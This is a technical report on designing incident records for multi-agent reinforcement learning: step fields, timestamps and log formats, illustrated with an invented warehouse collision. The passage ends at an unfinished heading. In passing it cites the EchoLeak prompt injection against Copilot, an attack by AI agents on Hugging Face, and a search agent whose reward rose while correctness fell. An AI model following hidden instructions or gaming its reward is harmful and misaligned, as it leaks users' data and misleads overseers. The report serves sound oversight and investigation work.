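# Logging states, actions, rewards and transitions in multi-agent reinforcement learning for investigation after an incident

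## The parts of a multi-agent learning system and its records

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error to act in one shared environment. The programs may steer warehouse robots or cars, play on a simulated football team, or trade in an electronic market. When something goes wrong, investigators have to work out what input each program received, what it did, and how the environment changed. They work from stored data called the incident record, which covers the time before, during and after the harmful event. The structure of the learning problem determines most of what belongs in this record.

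### One learner, then several

In reinforcement learning, an agent makes decisions and acts in an environment. When the agent takes an action, the environment changes and the agent receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The designer writes the rule that assigns rewards, but doesn't have to label the correct action at each point. Training produces a policy, a function that turns the agent's observations into a choice of action. Often the policy gives a probability for each action, and the software draws one using those probabilities. An episode is one complete run, from a starting situation to an end such as a finished game or a time limit.

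When several agents act in the same step, the environment responds to their joint action, the combination of all their individual actions. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses a toy task in which three robots collect apples on a grid. Each robot has six possible actions, which makes 6³ = 216 joint actions. Robots and apples have skill levels, and robots standing next to an apple can collect it only if their levels add up to at least the apple's. If all three robots choose "collect" and an apple disappears, every robot receives a reward of +1. One robot's action may have had no effect because its level was too low, yet its action and reward are the same as the others'. Albrecht and colleagues call the problem of finding out whose action earned the reward multi-agent credit assignment, and they consider an efficient, scalable solution to be still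 open. An investigator faces the same problem when trying to find out whose actions contributed to an incident.

The +1 in that task is a shared reward, since every agent receives the same number. Individual rewards differ from agent to agent. In a warehouse with 100 robots, another of the textbook's examples, the designers could reward each robot for the orders it completes itself, or reward all 100 whenever any robot completes one. This choice matters after an accident because investigators can't tell which robot was at fault from a log of shared rewards alone.

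### The formal model

The most general model in the textbook is the partially observable stochastic game. "Game" here means any interaction with rewards, "stochastic" means that chance plays a part, and "partially observable" means that agents may receive incomplete information. Its elements are:

- a set of agents, numbered 1 to n;
- a set of states, where a state s is the full condition of the environment at one moment (some states end the episode, and a starting distribution gives the probability of beginning in each of the others);
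- for each agent i, a set of actions, so that one choice aᵢ from every agent makes up the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ);
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the environment moves from state s to state s′ under joint action a;
- for each agent i, a reward function Rᵢ(s, a, s′), which depends on the old state, on what *all* the agents did, and on the new state;
- for each agent i, a set of observations and an observation function Oᵢ(oᵢ | a, s′), the probability that agent i receives observation oᵢ once joint action a has led to state s′.

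The game then runs as a loop. Each agent receives an observation. Its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives a probability for each action, where hᵢ is the agent's observations so far. The environment moves to a new state according to T, and each agent receives its reward.

The observation functions can describe many of the things that go wrong in practice, such as a camera with a limited view, a noisy sensor, or a teammate whose actions nobody else can see. They also cover communication. An agent's action can include both a movement and a message, and the receiving agent's observation function can garble or drop the message. An investigator therefore needs to know both what the sender sent and what the receiver observed.

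The next state depends only on the current state and joint action (the Markov property), so a record of both is enough to explain the next state in the model, apart from chance. A policy, however, uses the whole history of observations. In practice that history is often too long to feed in, so developers use a recurrent neural network, which compresses it into an internal memory called the recurrent state. This memory starts at zero in each episode and changes with every observation. Two robots with identical policies and identical current observations can therefore act differently, and an investigator with only the current observations could not explain why.

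Albrecht and colleagues use ĥ for the full history of states, joint observations and joint actions, which is the record an investigator would ideally have. In a simulator, the main limit on logging this history is disk space. In a physical warehouse, investigators have only sensor readings, not the state, and nobody knows the transition function T or the observation functions exactly. In their textbook, Albrecht and colleagues write that for most real applications the best one can get is a simulator that produces samples from these functions. An incident record from a physical system therefore only approximates ĥ, and disputes about cause often concern what is missing from it.

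### Training and deployment

The learning algorithm updates the policies during training, and they usually stay fixed in deployment. Many training methods also use a critic, a second learned function that estimates future reward. The critic often receives the observations of all agents, or the full state, while each policy receives only its own agent's observations. The deployed agents run without the critic because the policies alone select actions.

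The reward can be absent in the same way. A policy of this kind does not need the reward as an input, so a deployed fleet can run for years without computing one. Unless the system was set up to calculate and store rewards, investigators who want them for the seconds before a crash must calculate them from the recorded states.

Incidents during training are difficult to investigate for a different reason. Rewards are plentiful, but policies change from one update to the next, and each agent's learning alters the conditions for the others. The same observation and action can therefore lead to very different results a day later. A reference to "the policy of robot 7" is ambiguous without a version number.

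### An invented example: two robots collide

The running example in this report is an invented warehouse with 40 robots. Ten times a second, each robot's policy chooses one of five actions: drive forward, turn left, turn right, wait, or operate the shelf lift. Together the robots make 400 decisions a second, and each step has 5⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10²⁷, possible joint actions, too many for any test programme to cover. In training, each robot was rewarded individually, gaining 10 points for every order it delivered and losing 0.05 points for each second under way and 10 points for a collision. One afternoon, robots 7 and 12 collide at a junction.

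An investigator would ask:

- What did each robot observe? A shelf may have hidden robot 12 from robot 7's sensors, or a message from robot 12 may never have arrived.
- What did each policy choose, given that observation and its memory of earlier ones?
- What did the motors carry out? Robot 12's policy may have chosen "wait" while a worn brake let it roll on.
- Who deviated first? It may have been neither of the two. A third robot, stalled in an aisle, could have pushed robot 12 onto a route it rarely took.
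- Did the reward encourage the behaviour?

It is hard to tell which agent deviated first, because the first to show measurable instability may simply be the most sensitive to a disturbance that began in another agent. In *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue that an explanation has to cover which agent deviated first, why others showed the effects before it did, and how the deviation spread. Investigators could not answer these questions well from a record limited to robots 7 and 12.

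Suppose that driving straight into the junction saves two seconds over waiting, which is worth 0.1 points. If driving in carries a probability p of a collision and waiting carries none, the expected penalty is 10p, so driving in has the higher expected reward whenever p is below 1%. A policy that accepts a one-in-200 chance of a crash there has learned what the reward function favours, even though a penalty of 10 looks severe. The fault would then lie in the reward design, and retraining robot 7 under the same rule would not correct it.

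Reading the reward function may still mislead an investigator, because developers often rescale rewards during training to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Albrecht and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. The second gives a reward of −0.1 and ends the episode with a probability of 1%. With the raw rewards, the first action is better, because repeating the second gives a total of −10 on average (−0.1 over an expected 100 steps). After rescaling, the second action can have a *positive* reward, and the agent may prefer to continue the episode for as long as possible. An investigator who knew only the raw rewards would conclude that training had discouraged the agent from continuing.

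### Replay buffers, dashboards and incident reports

Teams that train agents already store a lot of data, but it may not include an incident record. The most likely candidate is the replay buffer, a store of past experience that some algorithms reuse for training. In the single-agent form, each entry holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state, which closely resembles what an investigator wants.

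But the buffer has a fixed capacity, and once it is full, each new entry replaces the oldest. Albrecht and colleagues use a capacity of 10,000 entries in one small single-agent experiment. At ten decisions a second, a buffer of that size would hold about 17 minutes for one robot in the invented fleet, or 25 seconds if all 40 robots fed the same buffer. The training code draws entries at random to break up their sequence, which an investigator wants to follow, and the standard entry has no clock time or policy version. When each agent learns independently, its buffer also omits what the other agents observed and did.

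A common way to stabilise multi-agent training is to make the replay buffer smaller, because old experience no longer reflects how the other agents behave once they have learned. This leaves less of the training history for an investigator to examine. A 2017 variant by Foerster and colleagues, which the textbook describes, comes closer to what an investigator needs because it also stores the probabilities with which all agents chose their actions. Basic policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly, keep no replay buffer because they can learn only from data that the current policy has produced.

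A metrics dashboard has the opposite defect, because it may go back to the first day of training but keeps only averages. The standard display is the learning curve, which plots average return (the sum of rewards in an episode) against training time, typically averaged again over several runs with different random seeds. In the invented fleet, a robot that delivers one order a minute earns about 420 points an hour. The collision takes a combined 20 points from robots 7 and 12, which lowers the fleet's hourly average by half a point per robot, too little to notice on a chart. Shefin and colleagues likewise warn that team reward can hide an unstable policy in a single agent. Averages can also hide learning. When two agents play a game in which one's gain is the other's loss, both may improve while their curves show no clear progress.

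Unlike the incident record, an incident report is an explanation, written afterwards, of what happened and perhaps what should change. It can include evidence that no log holds, such as interviews or a photograph of the brake. But its writers have already selected and interpreted the evidence, so a reader who doubts that robot 7 was at fault cannot test that conclusion against observations the report leaves out. The incident record has to exist before the report, and it should allow a second investigator to reach a different conclusion.

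### Groups of language-model agents

The same description extends to groups of language-model agents trained with reinforcement learning. The language model is the policy. The text it receives, including instructions, earlier messages and the results of commands, is its observation history. Its actions are the text it writes and the tools it calls, such as those for running programs or opening web pages. The environment includes files, servers, people and the other agents. The transcript, which records the inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and results of one agent's run, is the closest equivalent to a robot's log.

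The formal model fits only loosely in several places. It has a fixed, finite set of observations, but here the observations are text of almost unlimited variety. This partly helps an investigator because a transcript can preserve each observation word for word, though it may be very long. A bigger problem is that the model starts with a list of agents, and in practice nobody may have made one. Two agents on separate tasks can affect each other through a shared server even if no designer planned it, and investigators then have to work out which agents were involved.

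A message written to a shared file belongs in the state, because it stays there and an agent that starts a week later can read it. In the textbook's treatment, by contrast, a message lasts for one step and leaves the environment unchanged. There may also be no joint reward, since training code can score each agent's task separately without assigning a value to what the group did together. Investigators would then have to examine many separate scores to determine whether the reward encouraged a collective behaviour.

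### Existing standards

There is no known published standard for incident records in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and the nearest material concerns AI systems in general. The *RAI Black Box* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI), a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, borrows the idea of the aircraft flight recorder. It would continuously record sensor data, internal status, decisions, the behaviour of both system and operator, and effects, each with time and location. Most of these items map easily onto multi-agent reinforcement learning. Sensor data correspond to observations, internal status to the recurrent state, and effects to transitions. The list does not include rewards or joint actions, and CSIRO leaves designers to decide what data to record and where to keep them.

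In mid-2026 ISO, the international standards body, listed ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging as "under publication". According to its abstract, the standard will provide common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes it as the technical counterpart of a European draft, EN 18229-1, with both serving the record-keeping requirements in Article 12 of the EU AI Act. The European draft was still at the enquiry stage, and BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists its British edition under 28 May.

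According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, the European draft separates changes in a system's internal factors, such as sensor values or performance, from changes in external ones, such as users or the environment. It is unclear where a second learned policy belongs, because robot 12 is part of the environment for robot 7 but part of the system for the investigator.

Commercial practice has a similar gap. The checklist in TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, written for heads of corporate security, includes the agent's identity, the model version, inputs, reasoning, tool calls and handoffs between tools, but not rewards or joint actions. Standards for vehicle recorders or industrial robots may well cover parts of a physical fleet's record. The general AI material gives an operator a reasonable structure for the data but doesn't specify most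 of what a multi-agent investigation would need.

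## What to record for each agent at each step

A step record is the entry for one agent at one decision. The invented fleet of 40 robots produces 400 of them every second. Each record should let an investigator trace a robot's behavior from its sensor readings to its wheel movements. Some information, most importantly the state, is the same for all 40 robots, so the logger can write it once per step in a shared entry that the 40 step records reference by step number.

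The test for each field is which question an investigator could not answer without it.

### Observation, state and memory

The record should contain the observation as the policy received it. Preprocessing software usually crops, rescales or averages the raw sensor readings before they reach the policy. Suppose robot 7's laser scanner measures distance along 20 beams in the sector ahead, and the preprocessing code passes only the average distance to the policy. As robot 7 nears the junction, a corner of robot 12 sticks out from behind a shelf. Two beams hit the corner at 1.5 metres and the other 18 hit a wall at 6 metres, so the policy receives (2 × 1.5 + 18 × 6) / 20 = 5.55 metres.

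The averaging removed robot 12 from the processed value, and an investigator needs both the raw scan and the processed value to discover this. An investigator with only the raw scan, which shows robot 12, would wrongly conclude that the policy had ignored an obstacle, while one with only the processed value would wrongly conclude that the scanner had missed it.

Public datasets often keep only one version of each observation. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente et al., 2026) presents an open-source library for recording and sharing reinforcement-learning data. The agents in its Atari collection acted on greyscale, resized and stacked frames, but the datasets store the original colour frames so that researchers can choose their own preprocessing. Anyone investigating those agents would have to reproduce their preprocessing exactly, and the library's optional JPEG compression would make this harder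 because it discards detail.

In one form of *RL4RS* (2021), a dataset from a real recommender system, the observation is a list of 256 numbers that a pre-trained model computes from features of the user and the context. A person can't read much from those numbers, so an investigator would also need the raw features, which the format allows as an alternative.

The state belongs in a separate field because investigators need to compare it with the observation to tell whether robot 7 lacked the information or had it and drove on. For a physical warehouse, this field can hold only an estimate, perhaps from ceiling cameras and the robots' own position reports, and should also include the estimate's source and likely error. Investigators can't use an estimate that may be off by half a metre to determine whether robot 12 was sticking out by ten centimetres.

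The same distinction applies to language-model agents. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give the example of a coding agent that leaves a bug in place because some of the terminal's error messages never reach it. They attribute this kind of failure to the scaffolding, the code that passes text between the model and its tools. The terminal's complete output is part of the state, and the observation is the part of that output that reached the model. A transcript assembled from the terminal's log instead of the model's input would make the agent appear to have overlooked messages it never received.

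The record also needs a field for the recurrent state, because an agent's choice can depend on earlier readings as well as current ones. To recompute this memory, the investigator must feed every stored observation since the last reset through the policy again. An hour and a half into a shift, that means more than 50,000 consecutive observations, and a single gap makes the result unreliable. Storing the recurrent state in every record, or at least at regular intervals, avoids the need for an unbroken history back to the last reset. The record should also mark every reset, because a robot that reboots mid-shift loses its memory and may lose track of another robot that has just passed behind a shelf.

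### From the policy's choice to the robot's movement

The record should include the probability that the policy gave to each action. Suppose robot 7 drove forward. If the policy gave "forward" a probability of 62%, this was its usual choice in that situation, and the investigator should look at training or at the observation. If the probability was 0.1%, the software drew a very unlikely action by chance, and the remedy would be to change how it draws actions, for instance by excluding very unlikely ones. Such draws are common in a large fleet. If every policy in the warehouse gave some dangerous action a probability of 0.1% at every step, 400 decisions a second would produce one such action every 2.5 seconds on average.

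The probability of the chosen action is enough to distinguish these cases. The probabilities of the other actions show which alternatives the policy was close to choosing. If "forward" had 62% and "wait" had 32%, a slightly different observation might have led the agent to wait. If "forward" had 62% and the rest was spread over turns, the agent was probably never close to waiting.

It is also useful to record which actions were available at each step, because an action may have zero probability due to a software rule rather than anything the policy learned. For example, the software may bar a robot from operating its lift while it is moving. *RL4RS* stores the available actions as an action mask, along with the probability of the item that the recommender picked.

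If an agent chooses among five actions, the logger can store the probability of each one in very little space. For a policy with continuous outputs, such as a steering angle, it can store the parameters of the distribution, usually a mean and a spread. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of text fragments at each position, so a practical logger would store only the probability of the chosen fragment and perhaps those of a few likely alternatives.

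Other software and hardware may change what a robot does after the policy chooses an action. Many robots have a safety filter, a separate program that checks the chosen action and can replace it, typically with a stop. The record should therefore include the action the policy chose, the command the filter passed on, and the movement the wheel sensors measured. If a worn brake let robot 12 roll, these entries would be "wait", "wait" and three centimetres forward, and the investigator would not need to examine the policy.

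Logging only executed actions can also make it hard to see that a policy is dangerous. If a filter blocks 99 of every 100 attempts to drive into an occupied junction, the log contains only one dangerous action for every 100 the policy chose. The operator would discover how often the policy makes these attempts only after the filter failed or someone loosened it.

The record should also include the filter's input and the reason for its decision. If robot 7's filter reads the same averaged distance as its policy, the filter will fail to detect robot 12 for the same reason the policy did, so it isn't an independent safeguard.

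For agents that use software tools, Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep a description of every action the agent performed or attempted with a tool. They also count the outputs of classifiers and other guardrails as activity logs. Recording attempts matters because the receiving system may have no record of them. For example, if a guardrail blocks a request to an outside server, that server's log won't show the request.

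### Whether the actions worked

The record needs the transition (the state before and after each joint action), because even a complete list of executed actions does not show that any of them had an effect.

The clearest evidence comes from a study of CAGE Challenge 2, a cyber-defence competition. Each entrant submitted an agent to defend a simulated computer network against several rule-based attackers provided by the organisers. In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied two of the submitted defenders, both open source and trained with deep reinforcement learning. They ran nine configurations of 1,000 episodes each. The competition's official script logged the actions and the total reward. Claypoole and colleagues also logged the true state of 12 hosts (computers on the network) so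 that they could check what each action had changed.

Some important actions were between 40% and 99% ineffective. The first-place defender spent about 56% of its actions on "Remove", the command for clearing an attacker off a host, and these almost never worked. Someone reading the official log would have thought they did, because more than half of the entries would be attempts to remove an intruder and the defender had the winning total reward.

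An action can have no effect without being a mistake. "Remove" changes nothing on a host that has no intruder, and a defender with nothing better to do might lose little by trying it. To distinguish this from a failed attempt against a real intruder, the investigator must know the state before the action as well as whether anything changed. The percentages describe two agents in one simulation and can't be used to estimate how often a robot's actions fail.

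When several agents act in the same step, the logged transition may not show which of them caused a change. Claypoole and colleagues point out this problem for an attacker and a defender acting on the same host. It also arises when two robots push the same shelf within a tenth of a second. If a simulator applies the actions one after another, the logger can save the state between them. In a physical fleet, the wheel and contact sensors can record more often than the policy chooses actions. At 100 readings a second, there would be ten readings in each step of a tenth of a second.

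Recording the next state separately is unnecessary, because it is the same as the state at the start of the following step. *RL4RS* still repeats the next state, observation and action in every row. This roughly doubles the size, but each row remains usable if the following row is missing, which may justify the extra storage for the few seconds around an incident.

### Rewards

A single total reward can hide an accident. Suppose a robot in the invented fleet bumps into another in the same step in which it delivers an order. It gains 10 points for the delivery, loses 10 for the collision and loses 0.005 for the tenth of a second under way. The total is −0.005, the same as for an uneventful step. The record should therefore store the components separately, as 10 for delivery, −10 for collision and −0.005 for time.

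It should also store the version of the reward code, because components do not always add up. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a language-model agent that learned to answer questions by searching. Its final reward combined a measure of correctness, F₁, with several extra terms:

R = F₁ + F₁ · sigmoid(F₁) · (grounding + cost + redundancy + action penalty)

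F₁ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the answer's words overlap with the correct answer's, and the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0.5 to about 0.73 over that range. If the terms in brackets add up to 1, an answer with an F₁ of 0.5 receives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.62 × 1, or about 0.81. A wrong answer with an F₁ of 0 receives 0, however well it does on the other terms. An investigator with the components but not the formula could not reconstruct either total.

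Verma's log also records the version number of the parser, the code that extracts the answer from the model's text. Investigators can then distinguish a wrong answer from a correct one that the parser failed to read. If the training code rescales rewards, the record needs both the raw value and the value the learning algorithm used.

Verma adopted this formula because an earlier reward, a plain weighted sum, had failed. The agent improved on grounding, cost and redundancy while the share of exactly correct answers fell, and the training score looked good throughout. This is one practitioner's experience on one or a few graphics processors, but it agrees with the CAGE result: a high reward is evidence that the agent did what the reward function counts, and an investigator still has to establish what else it did. Logging the components would reveal the search agent's problem, since the correctness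 term falls while the others rise. It might not reveal the CAGE winner's useless commands, because components cover only behaviour that a designer thought to measure, so the investigator also needs the transitions.

A deployed fleet usually computes no reward because its policies run without one, and some quantities in the reward function may exist only in the simulator. Investigators can calculate the reward later if the operator has kept the reward code and everything the function depends on, which in general means the state before the step, all the actions, and the state after it. For the invented fleet, the only inputs needed would be which orders each robot delivered, when it was under way, and when it touched something.

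The last item, contact between robots, is the difficult one. A simulator can record exactly when two robots touch, but a real robot needs a contact switch, or at least a record of sudden deceleration. If the designers left out both, investigators cannot later calculate the collision term with certainty. Any reward that investigators calculate afterwards should go in a separate field, so that nobody mistakes it for one the system computed at the time.

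The log must also distinguish a missing reward from a reward of zero. *Agent Lightning* (2025), which describes a method for training language-model agents, represents a run as a series of calls, each paired with a reward, and notes that in many real-world scenarios only the final reward exists. If a logger filled the earlier positions with zeros, an investigator might think a grader had examined those calls and found nothing to reward. Some data have no rewards at all, such as the 969 web navigation demonstrations in the Minari collection.

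### How the run ended

Reinforcement-learning software distinguishes termination, when the environment reaches an end such as a crash, from truncation, when a time limit cuts the episode off. Younis and colleagues keep them apart because confusing them distorts learning. Many algorithms value a situation by the reward still to come, which is zero after a termination but may not be after a truncation, because the task would have continued. If the code treated the end of a shift as a termination, it would treat the position of a robot five seconds from a delivery as worthless, even though the robot could still have earned 10 points.

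The entries may also stop with neither flag set, perhaps because the robot lost power or the logger failed. This is often the most interesting case for an investigator, and an explicit end marker makes it recognisable.

Episodes don't suit a fleet that works around the clock. Younis and colleagues acknowledge that Minari, which stores and reads data by episode, is poorly suited to open-ended tasks without clear boundaries. An operator can divide the data by shift or by order instead, as long as the log records why each segment began and ended and whether the recurrent state carried over. Otherwise an investigator might wrongly assume that robot 7's memory was empty at the start of a shift.

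### How existing formats compare

RLlib, the reinforcement-learning library of the open-source Ray project, has a data structure for multiple agents. According to Ray's *MultiAgentEpisode*, it keeps a separate sequence for each agent and a map between the environment's steps and the agent's own. For an agent that receives an observation only at every second step, the map reads 0, S, 1, S, 2, where S marks a step that the agent skipped. An investigator can use the map to see which agents were active at the same moment. The structure can also store extra model outputs, including the model's recurrent state.

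It is designed for training, however, and fills in some missing data for that purpose. Suppose that robot 7 drives forward, crashes, and sends no further observation. RLlib then duplicates the robot's last observation, so the record shows the same reading of a clear junction before and after the crash. An investigator could easily mistake this for a frozen sensor. According to a comment in Ray's source code, the duplicate is a technical fix and the final observation is never used for learning. The duplicate is therefore harmless in training, but an incident record needs an empty field in its place.

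The source code makes other similar changes. It adds up an agent's rewards between two observations, so a collision and a delivery could cancel out. In some cases it replaces a missing reward with 0.0. It deletes rewards that arrive before an agent's first observation because there is nothing to learn from them. It treats an agent that has never taken a step as absent from the episode, which could remove a broken-down robot that was blocking the others in an aisle. But it raises an error if a time limit cuts an agent off without a last observation, because the learning algorithm would need that observation. Ray also warns that this interface is in alpha and may change. An operator who uses RLlib can avoid most of these problems by logging the environment's raw output before it reaches the episode structure.

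RLDS, a format from Google researchers (Ramos, Girgin and colleagues, *RLDS*, 2021), is more faithful to the original data because it is designed to preserve everything that passes between agent and environment. Each step holds an observation, an action, a reward and a discount (the weight that a learning algorithm gives to later rewards), plus flags for the first step, the last step and a true terminal state. Only the observation is defined in the last step, which avoids inventing an action or a reward.

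Ramos and colleagues also note that RLDS stores each reward beside the action that earned it, whereas other datasets store it beside the observation that followed. Someone who confused the two conventions would attach the collision penalty to the wrong action, one step too late, so the record should state which convention it follows.

The basic RLDS layout describes one agent. Custom fields can hold an agent's identity, the network's raw outputs or the policy's weights, but each team has to choose and name these fields. Nothing in the layout links one agent's steps to another's.

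Logs from language-model training usually have one line of text per episode. Verma's version covers rewards better than the other two formats. It covers observations less well because it identifies the prompt by a hash (a short code computed from the text) and keeps only a digest of what the tools returned. Investigators can use hashes to check whether two prompts were identical, but not to recover the prompts, so the full text must be stored elsewhere.

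| Field | RLlib | RLDS | Verma's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Yes, for each agent; sometimes duplicated at the end | Yes | Hash of the prompt, digest of tool results |
| True state | No field of its own | No field of its own | No |
| Recurrent state | Among the extra model outputs | Custom field | Not applicable |
| Action probabilities | Among the extra model outputs | Custom field | No |
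| Chosen and executed action | One field for both | One field for both | Full text and tool calls |
| Reward | One number per agent | One number | Total, components and code version |
| Ending | Terminated or truncated | Last step and terminal state | Truncated or not |
| Several agents | Yes, with a map of steps | No common structure | No |

None of the three has separate fields for the action the policy chose and the action the machine took. This is understandable in a simulator, where the two are normally the same.

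### From fields to causes

The list of fields to log comes mostly from training software, so it is useful to check it against the way incident investigators classify evidence. Ezell and colleagues adapt methods from areas such as aviation and sort the causes of AI agent incidents into three types. System factors come from development and design, including training data, learning methods and scaffolding. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or carried out an action. They use "cognitive" as an analytical category and do not claim that an agent has a human-like mind.

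Their framework then links each kind of evidence to the causes that it can help to identify. It was written with language-model agents in mind, but most of it carries over to a robot:

| Evidence in the framework | Counterpart for robot 7 | Causes it can help identify |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts and external information | Assigned order, sensor readings, messages received | Contextual |
| Scaffolding logs, including guardrails | Preprocessing and safety filter | System |
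| Reasoning traces | None; the nearest are action probabilities and recurrent state | All three |
| Responses and actions | Chosen and executed actions | All three |
| Timestamps and identifiers | Clock time, step number, robot and policy version | All three |
| Seeds, versions and settings | Run manifest, the entry that fixes them for the whole run | All three, mainly for reconstruction |
| Tool state and errors | State before and after, motor and brake faults | Contextual |

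The step record roughly follows the order of the four cognitive functions: observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. An observation failure appears as a difference between the state and what the policy received, and an execution failure as a difference between the chosen and the measured action. Understanding and decision-making are much harder to separate in a robot, because a single network turns numbers into probabilities with no intermediate output that a person can read. A language model's written reasoning may help separate them, though Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always reflect the reasoning behind the final action.

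Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. They could not determine from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a trusted request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The two failures need different fixes, and to tell them apart, investigators would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning traces.

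The framework has no row for rewards or for the joint action, so an operator would have to add both for multi-agent reinforcement learning. It recommends logs from every model in a multi-model system, but it treats those models as components of one agent.

### A complete record for robot 7

The table shows an invented record of robot 7's decision to enter the junction. The shift began at 13:00 and there are ten steps a second, so step 52,308 falls at 14:27:10.8. Robot 7 was moving at 1.5 metres a second and hit robot 12 one second later, at step 52,318.

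| Field | Value | Set |
|---|---|---|
| Run and step | Afternoon shift, step 52,308 | Minimum |
| Time | 14:27:10.8 by robot 7's clock | Minimum |
| Agent and policy | Robot 7, policy version 31 | Minimum |
| Observation received | Average distance ahead 5.55 m; speed 1.5 m/s; next stop, shelf 214; no messages | Minimum |
| Preprocessing | Version 4 | Minimum |
| Raw scan ahead | 18 beams at 6.0 m, 2 beams at 1.5 m | Fuller |
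| Recurrent state before the decision | 128 numbers; last reset at step 0 | Minimum |
| Available actions | All except the lift, which is locked while moving | Fuller |
| Probabilities | Forward 0.62, wait 0.32, left 0.03, right 0.03, lift 0 | Fuller |
| Chosen action and its probability | Forward, 0.62 | Minimum |
| Safety filter | No override | Minimum |
| Filter's input | Average distance ahead 5.55 m | Fuller |
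| Measured movement | 0.15 m forward | Minimum |
| State before and after | Shared entries 52,308 and 52,309, estimated from ceiling cameras, error up to 0.05 m | Minimum |
| Reward at the time | None computed | Minimum |
| Inputs for a later reward | No delivery; under way for 0.1 s; no contact | Minimum |
| Reward calculated afterwards | Delivery 0, time −0.005, collision 0; reward code version 6 | Fuller |
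| Ending | Neither terminated nor truncated | Minimum |

The reward for this step is the same as for thousands of others. The 10-point penalty was recorded at step 52,318, when robot 7 was probably too close to stop. An investigator who searched for the largest negative reward would therefore find the crash but miss the earlier decision that made it likely. The probabilities suggest that the policy chose as it normally does when the observation shows a clear junction. The raw scan contradicts that observation, and the filter used the same wrong distance as the policy.

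With only the minimum set, the investigator would still learn from the shared state that robot 12 was 1.5 metres ahead while the policy received 5.55 metres, but would not know whether the scanner, the averaging or an obstruction caused the difference. The minimum set is enough to show which two stages of the decision a fault lies between, and the fuller set often identifies the fault itself.

During training, the fuller set should also include the reward the learning algorithm used and, if there is a critic, its estimate of future reward. A high estimate just before a crash would suggest that the critic had not learned to recognise the danger. For a group of language-model agents, the minimum would be the exact text each model received, everything it wrote, each tool call with its result and any guardrail decision, and the state of shared files before and after each change.

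## Timestamps and the order of events across agents

Robot 7's step record in the invented warehouse has one timestamp, 14:27:10.8 by the robot's own clock. An investigator can use it to find the entry, but not to tell how old the laser scan was when the policy used it, or whether another robot made its choice before or after robot 7. Working out the scan's age requires several timestamps per entry. Ordering two robots' choices requires either clocks that agree closely or a record of communication between the robots.

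### Five times for one decision

A single step number covers events that happen at different times. The sensor captures an observation, the policy receives it, the policy chooses an action, the action takes effect, and some code assigns a reward. The table gives invented times for these events for robot 7 at step 52,308, when it was driving at 1.5 metres a second.

| Event | Time by robot 7's clock | Distance driven since the scan |
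|---|---|---|
| Scanner captured the scan | 14:27:10.730 | 0 |
| Policy received the processed observation | 14:27:10.780 | 7.5 cm |
| Policy chose "forward" | 14:27:10.800 | 10.5 cm |
| Wheels responded to the command | 14:27:10.840 | 16.5 cm |
| Investigator's software calculated the reward | Two days later | Not applicable |

If the record held only the time of the choice, an investigator would compare the scan with the state at 14:27:10.800 and find the obstacles ahead about 10 centimetres nearer than the scanner had measured. The investigator might then suspect bad calibration. If the record also includes the capture time, the investigator can compare the scan with the state at that time, and the difference disappears.

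The intervals also help to locate delays. The preprocessing software accounts for the 50 milliseconds between capture and receipt, and the safety filter, onboard network and motor controller account for the 40 between choice and response. If an overloaded processor stretched the 50 milliseconds to 400, the policy would be steering by a scan taken 0.6 metres back, and the distances in the scan would still look normal.

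For language-model agents, these intervals can be much longer. Suppose an agent reads a shared file at 10:00:00, writes for 40 seconds, and saves a new version at 10:00:40, overwriting a correction that another agent saved at 10:00:15. If the log gives only 10:00:40 for the first agent's work, that agent appears to have seen the correction and discarded it. Some transcripts don't give a time for each action, including those from the July 2026 attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

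The log entry for a reward needs both the step it scores and the time the code computed it. A grader may score a language-model agent's run hours after it ended, and other agents may have changed the shared files by then. An investigator needs to know when the code computed the reward to check which version of the files the grader examined.

### Environment steps and agent steps

Agents may also act at different rates. Suppose the example warehouse has a traffic coordinator, another learned policy, which assigns routes once a second while the robots decide ten times a second. At environment step 52,308, the coordinator had made its latest decision at environment step 52,300, which was step 5,230 in its own count. The route robot 7 was following was therefore at least 0.8 seconds old.

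Even agents that make decisions at the same rate can end up with different step counts. Suppose robot 12 rebooted earlier in the shift and made no decisions for 30 seconds, or 300 steps. At environment step 52,308, its own count is 52,008. An investigator who matched the two robots' entries by their own counts would pair robot 7's decision with something robot 12 did 30 seconds later, well after the collision.

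The environment step number fixes this, but the agent's own count is still necessary. If robot 12's entries go from environment step 40,000 to 40,301 while its own count goes up by one, it made no decisions in between. If its own count also goes up by 301, the robot kept deciding and the entries for those decisions are missing from the log. Unlike the environment's count, the agent's count also matches the number of times its recurrent state has changed since the last reset. Each entry should therefore have both numbers, or the log should have a map between them like RLlib's.

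In *PettingZoo*, which introduces a library of multi-agent environments with a common programming interface, Terry, Black and colleagues (2020) point out that interfaces built around simultaneous steps need dummy actions for agents that are waiting their turn. In a log, a dummy action can look the same as a decision to wait, so the entry needs a flag that marks it as filler.

### The order of moves within a step

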